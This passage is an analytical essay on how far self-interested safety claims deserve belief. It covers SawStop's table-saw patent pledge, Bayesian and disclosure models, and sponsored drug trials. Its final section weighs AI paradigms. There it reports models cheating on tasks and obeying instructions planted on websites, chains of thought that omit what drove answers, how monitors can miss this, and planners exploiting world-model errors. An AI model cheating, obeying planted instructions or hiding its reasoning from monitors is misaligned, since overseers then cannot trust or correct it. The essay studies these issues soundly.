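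The CPSC's cost calculation couldn't settle the argument because it left out royalties. Economists usually exclude them when they ask whether a rule benefits society as a whole, since a royalty moves money from one party to another. But the monopoly objection was about who would get that money. Under its low cost estimate, the CPSC expected manufacturers to sell 419,000 bench saws a year. If SawStop had charged a $100 royalty on each, it would have collected about $42 million annually. The rule's benefits could still have exceeded its costs, even with buyers paying more and competitors financing SawStop.

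### How much did the patent pledge give away?

On February 28, 2024, SawStop promised to dedicate US patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day the rule took effect (SawStop 2024). Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said that opponents had called this patent their main obstacle. The patent describes the technology broadly and wasn't due to expire until 2033. SawStop's older patents were already running out, and ToolGuyd's *Table Saws Might Still Require SawStop Like Safety Tech* (2023) reports that the two that Bosch had infringed had expired. The promise was therefore a larger concession than giving up one of more than 100 patents suggests.

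SawStop made no similar promise about the rest of its patents. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) recounts that Howard told a CPSC hearing he knew of no other patents that would hinder competitors. "We are not a gatekeeper," he said, but he declined to commit to fair licensing terms. Eleven weeks after the pledge, SawStop sued Felder over three other patents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Table Saw Maker Says Austrian Rival Infringes 'Safety System' IP* (2024). The CPSC had cited Felder's system as evidence that manufacturers would have alternatives.

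The companies settled and the case ended on July 31, 2024, according to Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*, so no court decided whether Felder had infringed. But the lawsuit showed that SawStop was prepared to use its remaining patents against a different design, and competitors needed the pledge to rule that out.

The timing of the pledge also protected SawStop. Manufacturers would have needed one to three years to redesign their saws, and US patents cover making and using an invention as well as selling it. A competitor building prototypes before the rule took effect could therefore have infringed the patent that SawStop was about to give up. SawStop would meanwhile have had saws in production and two decades of experience. It had earned that experience, but it could have removed the legal risk to its competitors. The promise also required nothing of SawStop unless the government adopted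 the rule it wanted, so it was weak evidence of good faith.

A better pledge would have let manufacturers use every patent they needed to meet the 3.5-millimetre limit, either free or for a published royalty, starting when the CPSC issued its final rule. The CPSC had no power to license patents or control prices itself, but it could have asked for such a pledge before voting on the rule.

Such a pledge might even have made the rule bad for SawStop. Its cheapest saw cost $900, while the CPSC expected competitors to sell compliant saws from about $400. If they could have done so without paying SawStop, the company would have lost its main selling point. Whether the rule favoured SawStop therefore depended mostly on the patents, and the pledge covered only some of them.

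### What became of the rule

The CPSC never issued a final rule. On August 20, 2025, under new leadership, the CPSC (2025) announced it would withdraw several proposals that no longer matched its priorities and, in its view, failed to advance safety. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, also called for dropping the table saw rule. According to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*, the FTC objected to a requirement that manufacturers use one company's patented technology. The proposal contained no such requirement, though it could have had much the same effect.

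The withdrawal took effect on September 29, 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) states only that the CPSC no longer intends to issue the rule and would have to publish a new proposal if it later decided to issue one. It doesn't dispute the injury figures or the tests. SawStop's promise depended on the rule taking effect, so the company kept its patent.

More alternatives have since reached the market, but none for people who buy cheap saws. Felder now sells one in the United States starting at $14,998, according to Woodshop News' *Felder Brings K 700 PCS Sliding Table Saw to U.S. Market*. Woodshop News' *Waiting for the future* reports that Harvey has shown a saw it expects to sell for $8,000 to $12,000.

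### The price of ignoring an interested inventor

If the CPSC had rejected the 2003 petition because the petitioners owned the patents, it would still have known from hospitals that table saws cut off fingers. It would have been slower to learn that a saw could prevent these injuries even after the user had removed the guard. SawStop provided that information because it had more reason to produce it than anyone else did.

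Groups with no patents to sell agreed with SawStop about the hazard. Consumer Reports (2024) had campaigned for safer table saws for more than a decade, and the Consumer Federation of America (2024) also supported the rule. Together with SawStop, they formed a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition, an alliance between those who profit from a rule and those who support it on principle. But the consumer groups' support gave the CPSC a reason to examine the danger even if it distrusted SawStop completely.

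The CPSC expected manufacturers to sell between 220,000 and 419,000 bench saws a year under the rule. Based on its figures, saws sold in a single year without the device would cause about 12,000 to 23,000 injuries over their ten-year lives, including roughly 1,100 to 2,100 amputations. These estimates are based on the assumption that new saws are as dangerous as the average saw in use, so they would be much lower if PTI is right about guards. The device would turn most of the remaining injuries into shallow cuts.

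The CPSC would also have been wrong to accept the petition without looking at the patents, because SawStop could then have decided which competitors stayed in business and what they paid. But the CPSC could have dealt with that danger through licensing terms. Withdrawing the rule also gave up the limit on how deeply a saw may cut a user.

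## How much should a self-interested safety claim count as evidence?

SawStop stood to make millions of dollars from its warning about table saws, and the warning was accurate. Harold Brown secretly sought money from Westinghouse's competitors, but he was right that alternating current disturbs the heart more easily than direct current. So a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a safety claim false. Whether it should lower our confidence depends on how much of the claim we have to take on trust.

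Anyone can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it. The flaw in T. R. Hardin's letter about delayed boiler cut-offs would have been there even if he had never met anyone from a competing company. But readers often have to rely on the honesty of a person giving testimony. When Brown announced that Westinghouse's systems had killed 30 people, most readers couldn't investigate the deaths, so it mattered that he was working with Westinghouse's competitors.

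Most safety claims rest partly on evidence that readers can assess for themselves and partly on trust in whoever makes the claim. An engineer who reads a published crash test can reason about its temperatures and pressures, but she still has to trust that the company didn't leave out tests with unfavorable results.

### What a warning adds to what we already knew

How much a firm's warning should change our opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the firm would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that it would if the danger weren't. We multiply our prior odds that the danger is real by this ratio to get our new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the economist Paul Milgrom calls such news neutral in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

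Suppose firms A and B sell competing designs, and before either firm says anything, we think there is a 20% chance that B's is the more dangerous. If it is, A will certainly say so. If it isn't, there is still an 80% chance that A will say it is, because the claim gains A sales either way and A only sometimes worries about getting caught. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. A's warning raises the odds that B's design is more dangerous from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 0.3125, which is a probability of 0.3125 ÷ 1.3125, or about 24%.

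Now an independent laboratory tests B's design. The test detects a real danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds of danger to 2.81 and the probability to about 74%.

Suppose instead that A runs the tests itself, does ten of the same quality, and announces only that one was positive. If B's design is no more dangerous, the chance that all ten come out negative is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so A has a 65% chance of getting at least one false alarm to announce. If the danger is real, A is almost certain to get a positive result. The likelihood ratio is about 1 ÷ 0.65, or 1.54, and the probability rises to only 32%.

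| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability that B is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 20% |
| A's warning | 1.25 | 0.31 | 24% |
| A's warning and one positive independent test | 9 | 2.81 | 74% |
| A's warning and "a positive test", from ten that A ran | 1.54 | 0.48 | 32% |

If A had to publish all ten results and exactly one was positive, the same tests would clear B almost completely. A dangerous design would fail about nine of the ten tests and would have only a nine-in-a-billion chance of failing exactly one. A safe design would have a 39% chance of failing exactly one.

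These calculations assume that errors are independent both when B's design is dangerous and when it isn't. For example, one false alarm must not make another more likely. If all ten tests use the same faulty rig, ten positive results may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The calculations also assume that A's decision to issue the warning didn't depend on the test we count later. Otherwise, we would count the same evidence twice.

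The 0.8 figure reflects A's motive. That motive moves the likelihood ratio towards 1 but not below it, so learning that A stands to gain should move our estimate back towards the initial 20%, but not below it. The ratio would fall below 1 only if A was more likely to call B's design unsafe when it was safe than when it was unsafe, perhaps because A's own product was so poor that it had no other selling point.

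When a company is eager to accuse its competitors, its silence can be better evidence than its accusations. In this example, A always reports a real danger it knows of, so if A said nothing, we could conclude that it knew of none. AT&T's difficulty in citing cases of harm from competitors' equipment was evidence of this kind.

A probability of 24% may be too low to justify a ban but high enough to justify a test. Suppose the danger, if real, would cost the public $100 million, and a $30 million ban would prevent all of it. Without a test, a regulator does better to allow B's design and accept an expected loss of about $24 million. With the independent test, the regulator can wait for a positive result before banning the design. This lowers the combined expected cost of bans and missed dangers to about $11 million, so the test is worth up to $13 million. Regulators can't test everything, so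 even an unreliable accuser can help by pointing them to something worth testing.

### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences someone who knows less. In the model, the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

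Suppose a product's danger can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a firm wants the public to react as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is. People can't trust exact figures, because the firm would add 10 to each one if they did. But they can trust the words "low" and "high" if low means 0 to 30 and high means 30 to 100. They will then react to "low" as if the danger were 15 and to "high" as if it were 65, the middle of each range. A firm that knows the danger is 20 wants a reaction of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "low". If the danger is 30, the firm wants a reaction of 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so 30 is the boundary. If the firm wanted to add 25 points or more, people couldn't learn anything even from these two words.

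Someone accusing a competitor usually wants far more than 10 extra points, because more fear means more sales whether or not the accusation is true. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything when speaker and listener want the same thing, but when their interests are directly opposed, the listener does no better than if the speaker had babbled. This is why Edison's private letter to a colleague in 1886 is better evidence of his beliefs than his 1889 magazine article.

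A safety claim is no longer cheap talk once a lie can lead to a lawsuit or damage the firm's reputation. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, a speaker can stay silent but can't lie.

### When a firm can hide results but not falsify them

Suppose heaters cause one, two, three, four or five fires per million hours, with each rate equally likely, and every maker knows its own rate. Makers may publish the rate or withhold it, but the law prevents them from misstating it. If they all kept quiet, buyers would expect three fires, so makers with a rate of one or two would publish. Buyers would then expect four fires from a silent maker, the average of three, four and five, so a maker with a rate of three would publish too. The remaining silent makers would average 4.5, so a maker with a rate of four would publish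 as well. Only a maker with a rate of five has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers can infer its rate from its silence.

Milgrom proved a general version of this result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them. Buyers assume that anything the salesman withholds is bad, so his best strategy is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom notes that the economist Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument.

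The result depends on buyers being able to tell that the seller is withholding something. Readers of Brown's reports in 1888 who noticed that he had given his calves only alternating current couldn't tell whether he had hidden a direct-current test or never run one. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that full disclosure can break down once buyers are also unsure about the seller's own test. In the earlier example, suppose we think A was equally likely to have run one test or ten and would have announced any positive result. We should then put the chance that B is more dangerous at 44%, between the 74% for a single test and the 32% for the best of ten.

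*Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows that the more evidence we expect a claimant to have, the more sceptical we should be of an incomplete account. AT&T could take measurements across its whole network, while Thomas Carter was a small inventor, so a gap in AT&T's evidence deserved more suspicion than a gap in his.

Disclosure also fails when people can absorb only a few facts. In Milgrom's model, a buyer has time for only some of a salesman's observations, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, such as A's single positive test out of ten. The buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how many results the salesman had to choose from and discounts the ones he sees.

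Real buyers don't discount self-interested claims enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had people play a game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to the other. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the informed players guessed this correctly on average.

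### When rivals expose each other

Competition might solve the problem, because one firm may want to reveal what another hides. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examined this idea for information that a decision maker can verify. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a naive decision maker may learn the truth, because he needs less knowledge and less suspicion. In other settings, competition isn't generally enough for a decision maker who is naive or poorly informed.

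According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), full disclosure requires that somebody want the truth known, whatever it is. That condition fails when a fact embarrasses everyone involved. If gas and electric heaters both become dangerous after five years without cleaning, neither industry has much reason to mention it.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also give an example in which competition makes customers less informed. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, while the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company can test its own drug or stay quiet. If both stay quiet, each sells to 25% of patients. If both test, each sells to 34%, because more patients find a drug worth buying. But neither company tests, because a company that tests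 alone sells to only 20%. Most patients learn that its drug doesn't work well for them, and those who always buy a drug switch to the untested one.

The outcome changes if each company can test the other's drug. A company that exposes its competitor's drug raises its own share from 25% to 40%, so both do it and patients learn everything. This is a good argument against silencing firms that criticise competitors. Daimler had no stake in selling R1234yf, the car refrigerant it attacked, and it reported a danger that the refrigerant's makers had less reason to look for.

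Interested parties may also work harder than neutral ones to find evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which someone has to pay others to gather evidence, which takes effort, and can't watch them do it. He does better with two advocates on opposite sides than with one neutral investigator.

All of this assumes that the evidence can be verified. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari 2021) models two perfectly informed opponents who can misreport but lose more the bigger the lie. In the equilibria Vaccari considers realistic, each tells the truth some of the time and exaggerates the rest. When their reports conflict, the decision maker knows only that at least one is false and that the truth lies between them. New Yorkers who read Edison's and Westinghouse's conflicting claims about 1,000 volts were in this position.

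If the two opponents in Vaccari's model are evenly matched, the decision maker should side with whoever makes the more extreme report. This makes sense only where a large lie is harder or riskier to tell than a small one. In a newspaper dispute, the bolder exaggeration may be no harder or riskier, and it will probably get more attention.

### Costly signals and statements against interest

Milgrom cites Michael Spence's theory that talented workers get more education partly to show employers their talent. Education works as a costly signal because studying is harder for people without the talent, so faking it isn't worth the effort for them.

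Some acts seem to involve more sacrifice than they do. When Brown challenged Westinghouse to a duel by electric shock, he could expect a refusal, so he probably risked nothing. Daimler's recall was also cheap for a company of its size. Its later argon system is better evidence of sincerity, because by then Daimler had agreed to use R1234yf and no longer needed a case against it. Even so, adding the system let the company avoid admitting that it had been wrong.

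Proof that a safety claim is sincere also strengthens it less than one might expect. Suppose we know that A's engineers believe B's design is more dangerous. They would reach that belief 90% of the time if it were true, but also 50% of the time if it were false, because engineers tend to trust the designs they know. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, which raises the probability that B's design is more dangerous from our original 20% to only 31%. We would need to know what the engineers had seen to draw a stronger conclusion.

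A statement against interest is usually stronger evidence than a self-interested one. Suppose B admits that its own design is the more dangerous one. B might admit this only 40% of the time if it were true, but perhaps 2% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 20, which raises the probability that B's design is more dangerous from 20% to 83%.

The earlier disputes contain several statements of this kind. AT&T's own task force called the protective coupler an artificial barrier, Edison's assistant Arthur Kennelly conceded a critic's main point about Brown's dogs, and the Power Tool Institute's accident data showed too little kickback to support its argument. Each speaker would have found it easier to report the opposite.

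We first have to identify the interest correctly. A firm that asks for an expensive regulation may be raising its rivals' costs. SawStop's patent pledge depended on the government adopting the rule SawStop wanted.

### What happens when the seller pays for the test

Drug companies pay for many drug trials, so medical researchers have measured how a sponsor's interest affects the results. The largest review, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared trials sponsored by manufacturers with other trials. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

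Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The evidence is thinnest on safety, because only four papers compared results about harms. They gave a ratio of 1.37 with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with no effect or a large one in either direction.

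Lundh and colleagues couldn't explain the difference by the usual signs of a bad trial. Sponsored trials were more likely than other trials to conceal which patients were getting which treatment, and were no different on the other standard measures. A regulator who checks only whether a company followed good laboratory practice will therefore miss much of the problem.

Suppose independent trials favour a product 80% of the time when it is better than the alternative and 40% of the time when it isn't, so a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 2. If half the products are better, 60% of trials come out favourable. If sponsorship multiplied that rate by 1.27, it would rise to about 76%, the same as if sponsorship turned two in every five unfavourable results into favourable ones. Trials would then favour the product 88% of the time when it is better and 64% of the time when it isn't. The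 likelihood ratio would fall to about 1.4, so a favourable result from a sponsored trial would still be evidence, but much weaker.

Companies might sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will win, which would produce favourable results without any bias. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, avoided this problem by looking at trials in which drug companies compared their own antipsychotic with a competitor's. They removed the drugs' names and doses from the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials and asked two doctors, who didn't know the sponsors, which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors judged that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug.

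Trials comparing the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company paid for them. Two drugs can't each be better than the other for the same patients, so the companies' good judgement about what to sponsor can't explain the results.

If sponsors owned the better drug in half of these trials, an average success rate of 90% means that sponsors with the worse drug won at least 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a win was therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, the same as for A's unsupported warning, even though these companies had run randomised trials. This figure is only a rough guide, because thirty abstracts are a small sample and nobody knows whether the split was really half and half.

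Heres and colleagues looked for the cause in the full reports. In some of its trials, the maker of risperidone tested the drug at 2 to 6 milligrams a day. Competitors consistently gave more, up to 12 milligrams in some trials. Studies from the mid-1990s had found that doses above 8 milligrams caused more side effects without working any better. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20. Companies also described in detail the results that favoured their own drug, and mentioned other results briefly or left them out.

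The researchers emphasise that they couldn't prove any of this changed the results. Most of the problems were subtle, and the researchers saw no sign of deliberate deception. They also say that sponsored trials had better methods in many respects than independent ones, which were often too small to detect a difference. Their most useful suggestion is that a company ask its competitor which dose to use, since the competitor knows its own drug best.

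The pattern has persisted. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone, or 92%, and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. The pattern also appears in nutrition research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a survey of research on milk, juice and soft drinks. None of the 16 experiments funded by industry alone produced an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

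But some of the antipsychotic sponsors were right. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants and still found that some drugs worked better than others. Olanzapine, for example, beat risperidone, as its maker had claimed. Ignoring every trial that olanzapine's maker paid for would have discarded evidence for a correct conclusion.

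### Six checks on an accuser

A check on a safety claim is useful if firms with true claims pass it more often than firms with false ones. The models and the drug trials suggest six such checks.

1. The claimant states a mechanism, so that other people can look for it and no longer have to take the claimant's word.
2. Both designs face the same test conditions, preferably with each manufacturer choosing how to set up its own product. The antipsychotic trials show how much room a company has when it sets its competitor's dose.
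3. The claimant applies the same standard to its own product, counting all the serious hazards of each.
4. The remedy is no wider than the hazard. A firm that only wants to prevent fires can accept a shield around the hot part, but a firm that wants its competitor's customers needs a ban.
5. The claimant discloses who paid for the evidence and how many tests they paid for.
6. The claimant names in advance a result that would change its mind. If no result could, it would make the same claim whether or not the danger was real, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

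The table applies these checks to six earlier claims. "No" includes cases in which nothing suggests that the claimant met the check.

| Claim | Mechanism | Equal tests | Same standard | Narrow remedy | Open funding | Could change its mind | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison side on alternating current | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, but manageable |
| McDonnell & Miller on delayed boiler cut-offs | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Only if mounted too low |
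| Steel companies on plastic conduit | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes, mainly in tall buildings |
| AT&T on outside telephones | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, for faulty equipment |
| Daimler on R1234yf | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, but probably rare |
| SawStop on table saws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, and common |

The most revealing check was whether the proposed restriction matched the hazard. Edison's side, McDonnell & Miller, the steel companies and AT&T all wanted broader restrictions than the hazard required. Narrower measures were available: respectively, better insulation and burial, a higher mounting, a fire-resistant wall and a limit on voltage. SawStop's and Daimler's claims held up better when tested, as outside tests later confirmed that blades could stop in time and that the refrigerant could burn.

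None of the six seems to have named a result that would have changed its mind about the danger. Brown did name one in his challenge over Westinghouse's fuel efficiency, and he could have proposed a similar test of safety.

These cases can't show how well the checks separate real dangers from invented ones, because all six claims had some truth in them. The table's judgements also rely on hindsight and concern disputes that became well known. Someone applying the checks at the time would have had to leave several boxes blank.

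### Where the checks mislead

A safety claim can fail a check and still be true. Edison was wrong that danger depended on how far the voltage fluctuated, but he was right that alternating current was more dangerous than direct current. A regulator who dismissed the second claim because of the first would have made a mistake. The same could happen with any new hazard that people notice before they can explain it.

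Cynical claimants can also be right. Edison's advice to copy Westinghouse's equipment in order to condemn both clearly showed bad faith, but it did not change what 1,000 volts would do to a lineman. The steel companies packed a meeting, but they were right about smoke in tall buildings.

Sincerity can also mislead, by making a claim seem more reliable than it is. In the same month that Edison privately predicted that Westinghouse's system would kill people, he just as sincerely expected alternating current to be a poor business, and he was wrong about the business.

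A test can treat competing products equally and still be unrealistic. Daimler tested both refrigerants under the same conditions, but its tests couldn't show how often a crash would spray either one onto a very hot engine. A claimant that tests both products alike still needs to estimate how often its test conditions occur in ordinary use.

A broad rule is sometimes justified, because a narrow one works only if engineers know which properties cause the harm, as they did with telephones. If they don't know, or if the first failure couldn't be undone, whoever makes the safety claim should still have to explain why a narrower rule wouldn't work.

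The checks also lose value as firms learn them. Suppose 90% of firms with true claims pass a check and 30% of firms with false claims do, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the firms with false claims learn what regulators are looking for and 80% of them start to pass, the ratio drops to about 1.1. Any company can describe a plausible mechanism or add a line about funding, but passing a test that somebody else designs is much harder.

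## Do the claims that one kind of AI is safer hold up?

Some AI researchers now argue that the kind of AI they work on is safer than the alternatives. Many of those who say that language models are easy to oversee work for companies that sell them. Yann LeCun, whose company is developing a different kind of AI, calls language models uncontrollable. Yoshua Bengio has founded a non-profit to develop AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. LeCun and Bengio shared the Turing Award in computing, so outsiders can't settle the question by siding with the more eminent of the two.

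The newer designs have almost no record in everyday use, so claims about their safety are hard to check. These claims could still influence which design investors and regulators favour.

### What the designs are

An AI paradigm is a basic way of building AI systems. The dominant one is the large language model, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, puts the usual training data at about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. The model writes its answer one token at a time, adding each to the text it uses to predict the next. Developers can turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, that act on some of what it writes.

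Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tends to produce high-scoring answers.

A world model is a learned component that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. A world model doesn't act by itself. LeCun wants to connect it to a planner that chooses actions, while Bengio wants to use it mainly to answer questions.

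These paradigms overlap. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces a summary of V-JEPA 2, a world model that researchers trained on more than a million hours of video and then joined to a language model to answer questions about video. A claim that a paradigm is safe therefore usually depends on how a developer has combined the parts, and another developer can combine them differently.

### Reasoning that people can read

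*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) described an AI limited to producing text as arguably safer than one that could act in the physical world. That argument has weakened as developers have given language models tools that let them do more than produce text. The paper also said that explanations in words would probably be easier to understand than a robot's, but warned that an AI would still need some incentive to explain itself truthfully.

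The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) made a fuller case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They discuss programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals as ordinary sentences. Suppose such a program runs a greenhouse and stores the goal "Keep the plants alive through the winter." The owner can read and change the goal, and she doesn't have to define "alive" mathematically because the model has learned how people use the word. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this reduces three problems: designers rewarding the wrong behaviour, systems learning goals that fit the training examples but not later situations, and people being unable to tell what a system is doing.

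They had no AI product to sell. According to the version posted on the Alignment Forum, they wrote the paper for an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy while fellows at the Center for AI Safety. Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. In a reply to a critic, Kirk-Giannini said that it covers people losing control of an AI, not people deliberately using one to cause harm.

A sentence in the greenhouse program's memory doesn't prove that the language model is acting on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger technical reason to expect that the text a model writes affects what it does. Most leading language models use a design called the Transformer, which passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. A calculation that needs more steps than there are layers has to continue through the tokens the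 model writes, much as most people need paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. A second program, called a monitor, can read this text and block a suspicious action.

Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for its chain of thought, so the chain of thought is under less pressure to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues cite tests in which models cheated on a task or obeyed instructions planted on a website, and often wrote this openly in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that saw only the actions could have missed some of these cases.

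The main objection is that a chain of thought can leave out what produced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other language models, but not entirely so.

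If models' chains of thought revealed real misbehaviour only 25% of the time, a clean one would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose we estimate a 10% chance that a model is misbehaving, and a well-behaved model's reasoning always looks clean. One clean chain of thought would lower our estimate only to about 8%. But if the model misbehaved on ten separate occasions, a monitor would have a 94% chance of catching it at least once, assuming the disclosures were independent. Monitoring could therefore be more useful for discovering that a model has a dangerous tendency than for stopping a single disastrous act.

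Korbak and colleagues reply that most tests of this kind use simple questions. A model can follow a hint without writing down any reasoning, but it may be unable to plan a long cyberattack that way. This makes the low disclosure rates less worrying for complicated plans, but not for harmful acts that take little thought, such as deleting a file. Korbak and colleagues accept that some serious harms may not require difficult reasoning.

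Readable reasoning also depends on choices that developers can change. If they train a model to avoid suspicious phrases, the phrases may disappear while the behaviour continues. Heavier use of reinforcement learning could make the text drift from normal English. New designs could let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, although better behaved overall.

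Competition could make this worse. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" Transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead efforts towards an industry standard for readable reasoning. Both men co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

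Such a standard could also become a competitive weapon. If it required a readable chain of thought, it would be a specification standard and would exclude a world-model system that people could inspect in some other way. A performance standard could instead cover how reliably overseers detect dangerous behaviour, but nobody yet knows how to measure this well. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy-to-compute scores for whether someone can follow the reasoning and whether it includes what was needed to reach the answer, but a model could do well on both and still leave a hidden motive out of its reasoning.

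*Chain of Thought Monitorability* has 41 authors, 22 of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Those companies would benefit if governments came to see language models as the kind of AI that people can supervise. But the paper reads less like a sales pitch than this suggests. It recommends that developers publish monitoring results and reconsider designs that make reasoning unreadable, which could cost the three companies money. It also warns against a false sense of safety. Its authors also include Bengio and several researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

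The paper makes a good case for using chain-of-thought monitoring for as long as the monitoring works. It doesn't try to show that language models are safer than other paradigms, so a company that cited it to support that claim would go beyond the evidence.

### Guardrails inside the plan

In a 2025 talk transcribed by Language Log, LeCun said he wants AI systems to be safe "by design not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is extra training that makes a language model more likely to behave well, but it can't guarantee how the model will respond to an unfamiliar request. In a lecture at Brown University, LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

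In LeCun's design, a world model predicts the result of each possible plan. A task cost measures how far that result is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalise dangerous situations along the way. The system carries out the plan with the lowest total cost. Suppose a robot has to carry hot soup to a table. Its task cost is the number of seconds the trip takes, and its guardrail adds 100 if the robot would pass too close to a person.

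| Route | Task cost | Predicted guardrail cost | Predicted total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past a child in plain view | 10 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Around the far side of the room | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Behind the counter, where another child is sitting out of sight | 15 | 0 | 15 | 115 |

If the robot had only the first two routes, the guardrail would work, because avoiding the child is worth an extra 15 seconds. The guardrail has a real advantage over fine-tuning, because engineers can read the rule and raise the penalty, and the planner will apply the change to every plan it considers. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) also describes guardrails as "immutable", so nobody can persuade the robot to ignore the rule.

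The third route shows one way the design can fail. The world model doesn't include the child behind the counter, so the route looks fast and safe. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. They conclude from their survey of the research that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe.

The guardrail can also be wrong. If the engineers wrote it to protect only people, it won't stop the robot from spilling soup on a dog, and making the rule immutable preserves the mistake. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that LeCun's architecture could be controllable, but only if someone solves a hard problem in the module that computes its built-in costs. Language models have an advantage here because someone can tell them to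 be careful around living things, while LeCun's engineers must turn that instruction into a number that the system can calculate from its predictions.

A planner also makes errors in its world model more dangerous, because it searches for plans with good predicted outcomes. Some of those plans are good, and others only look good because the model is wrong about them. Suppose one plan in 1,000 looks excellent only because of an error. A planner that examines ten random plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, but a planner that examines 9,000 is almost certain to.

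Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in three published world models, two of which LeCun had presented in his 2026 lecture. In one task, the system had to move through a door in a wall. The planner generated 300 plans, used the best 30 to guide the next 300, and repeated this for 30 rounds. After every round, Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current choice to see whether it worked.

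The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30, even though the plans kept improving by the planner's own measure. With 60 rounds, it dropped to 28%. By the end of the normal search, the planner had replaced a working plan with a failing one on 64 of the 122 problems it had solved at some point.

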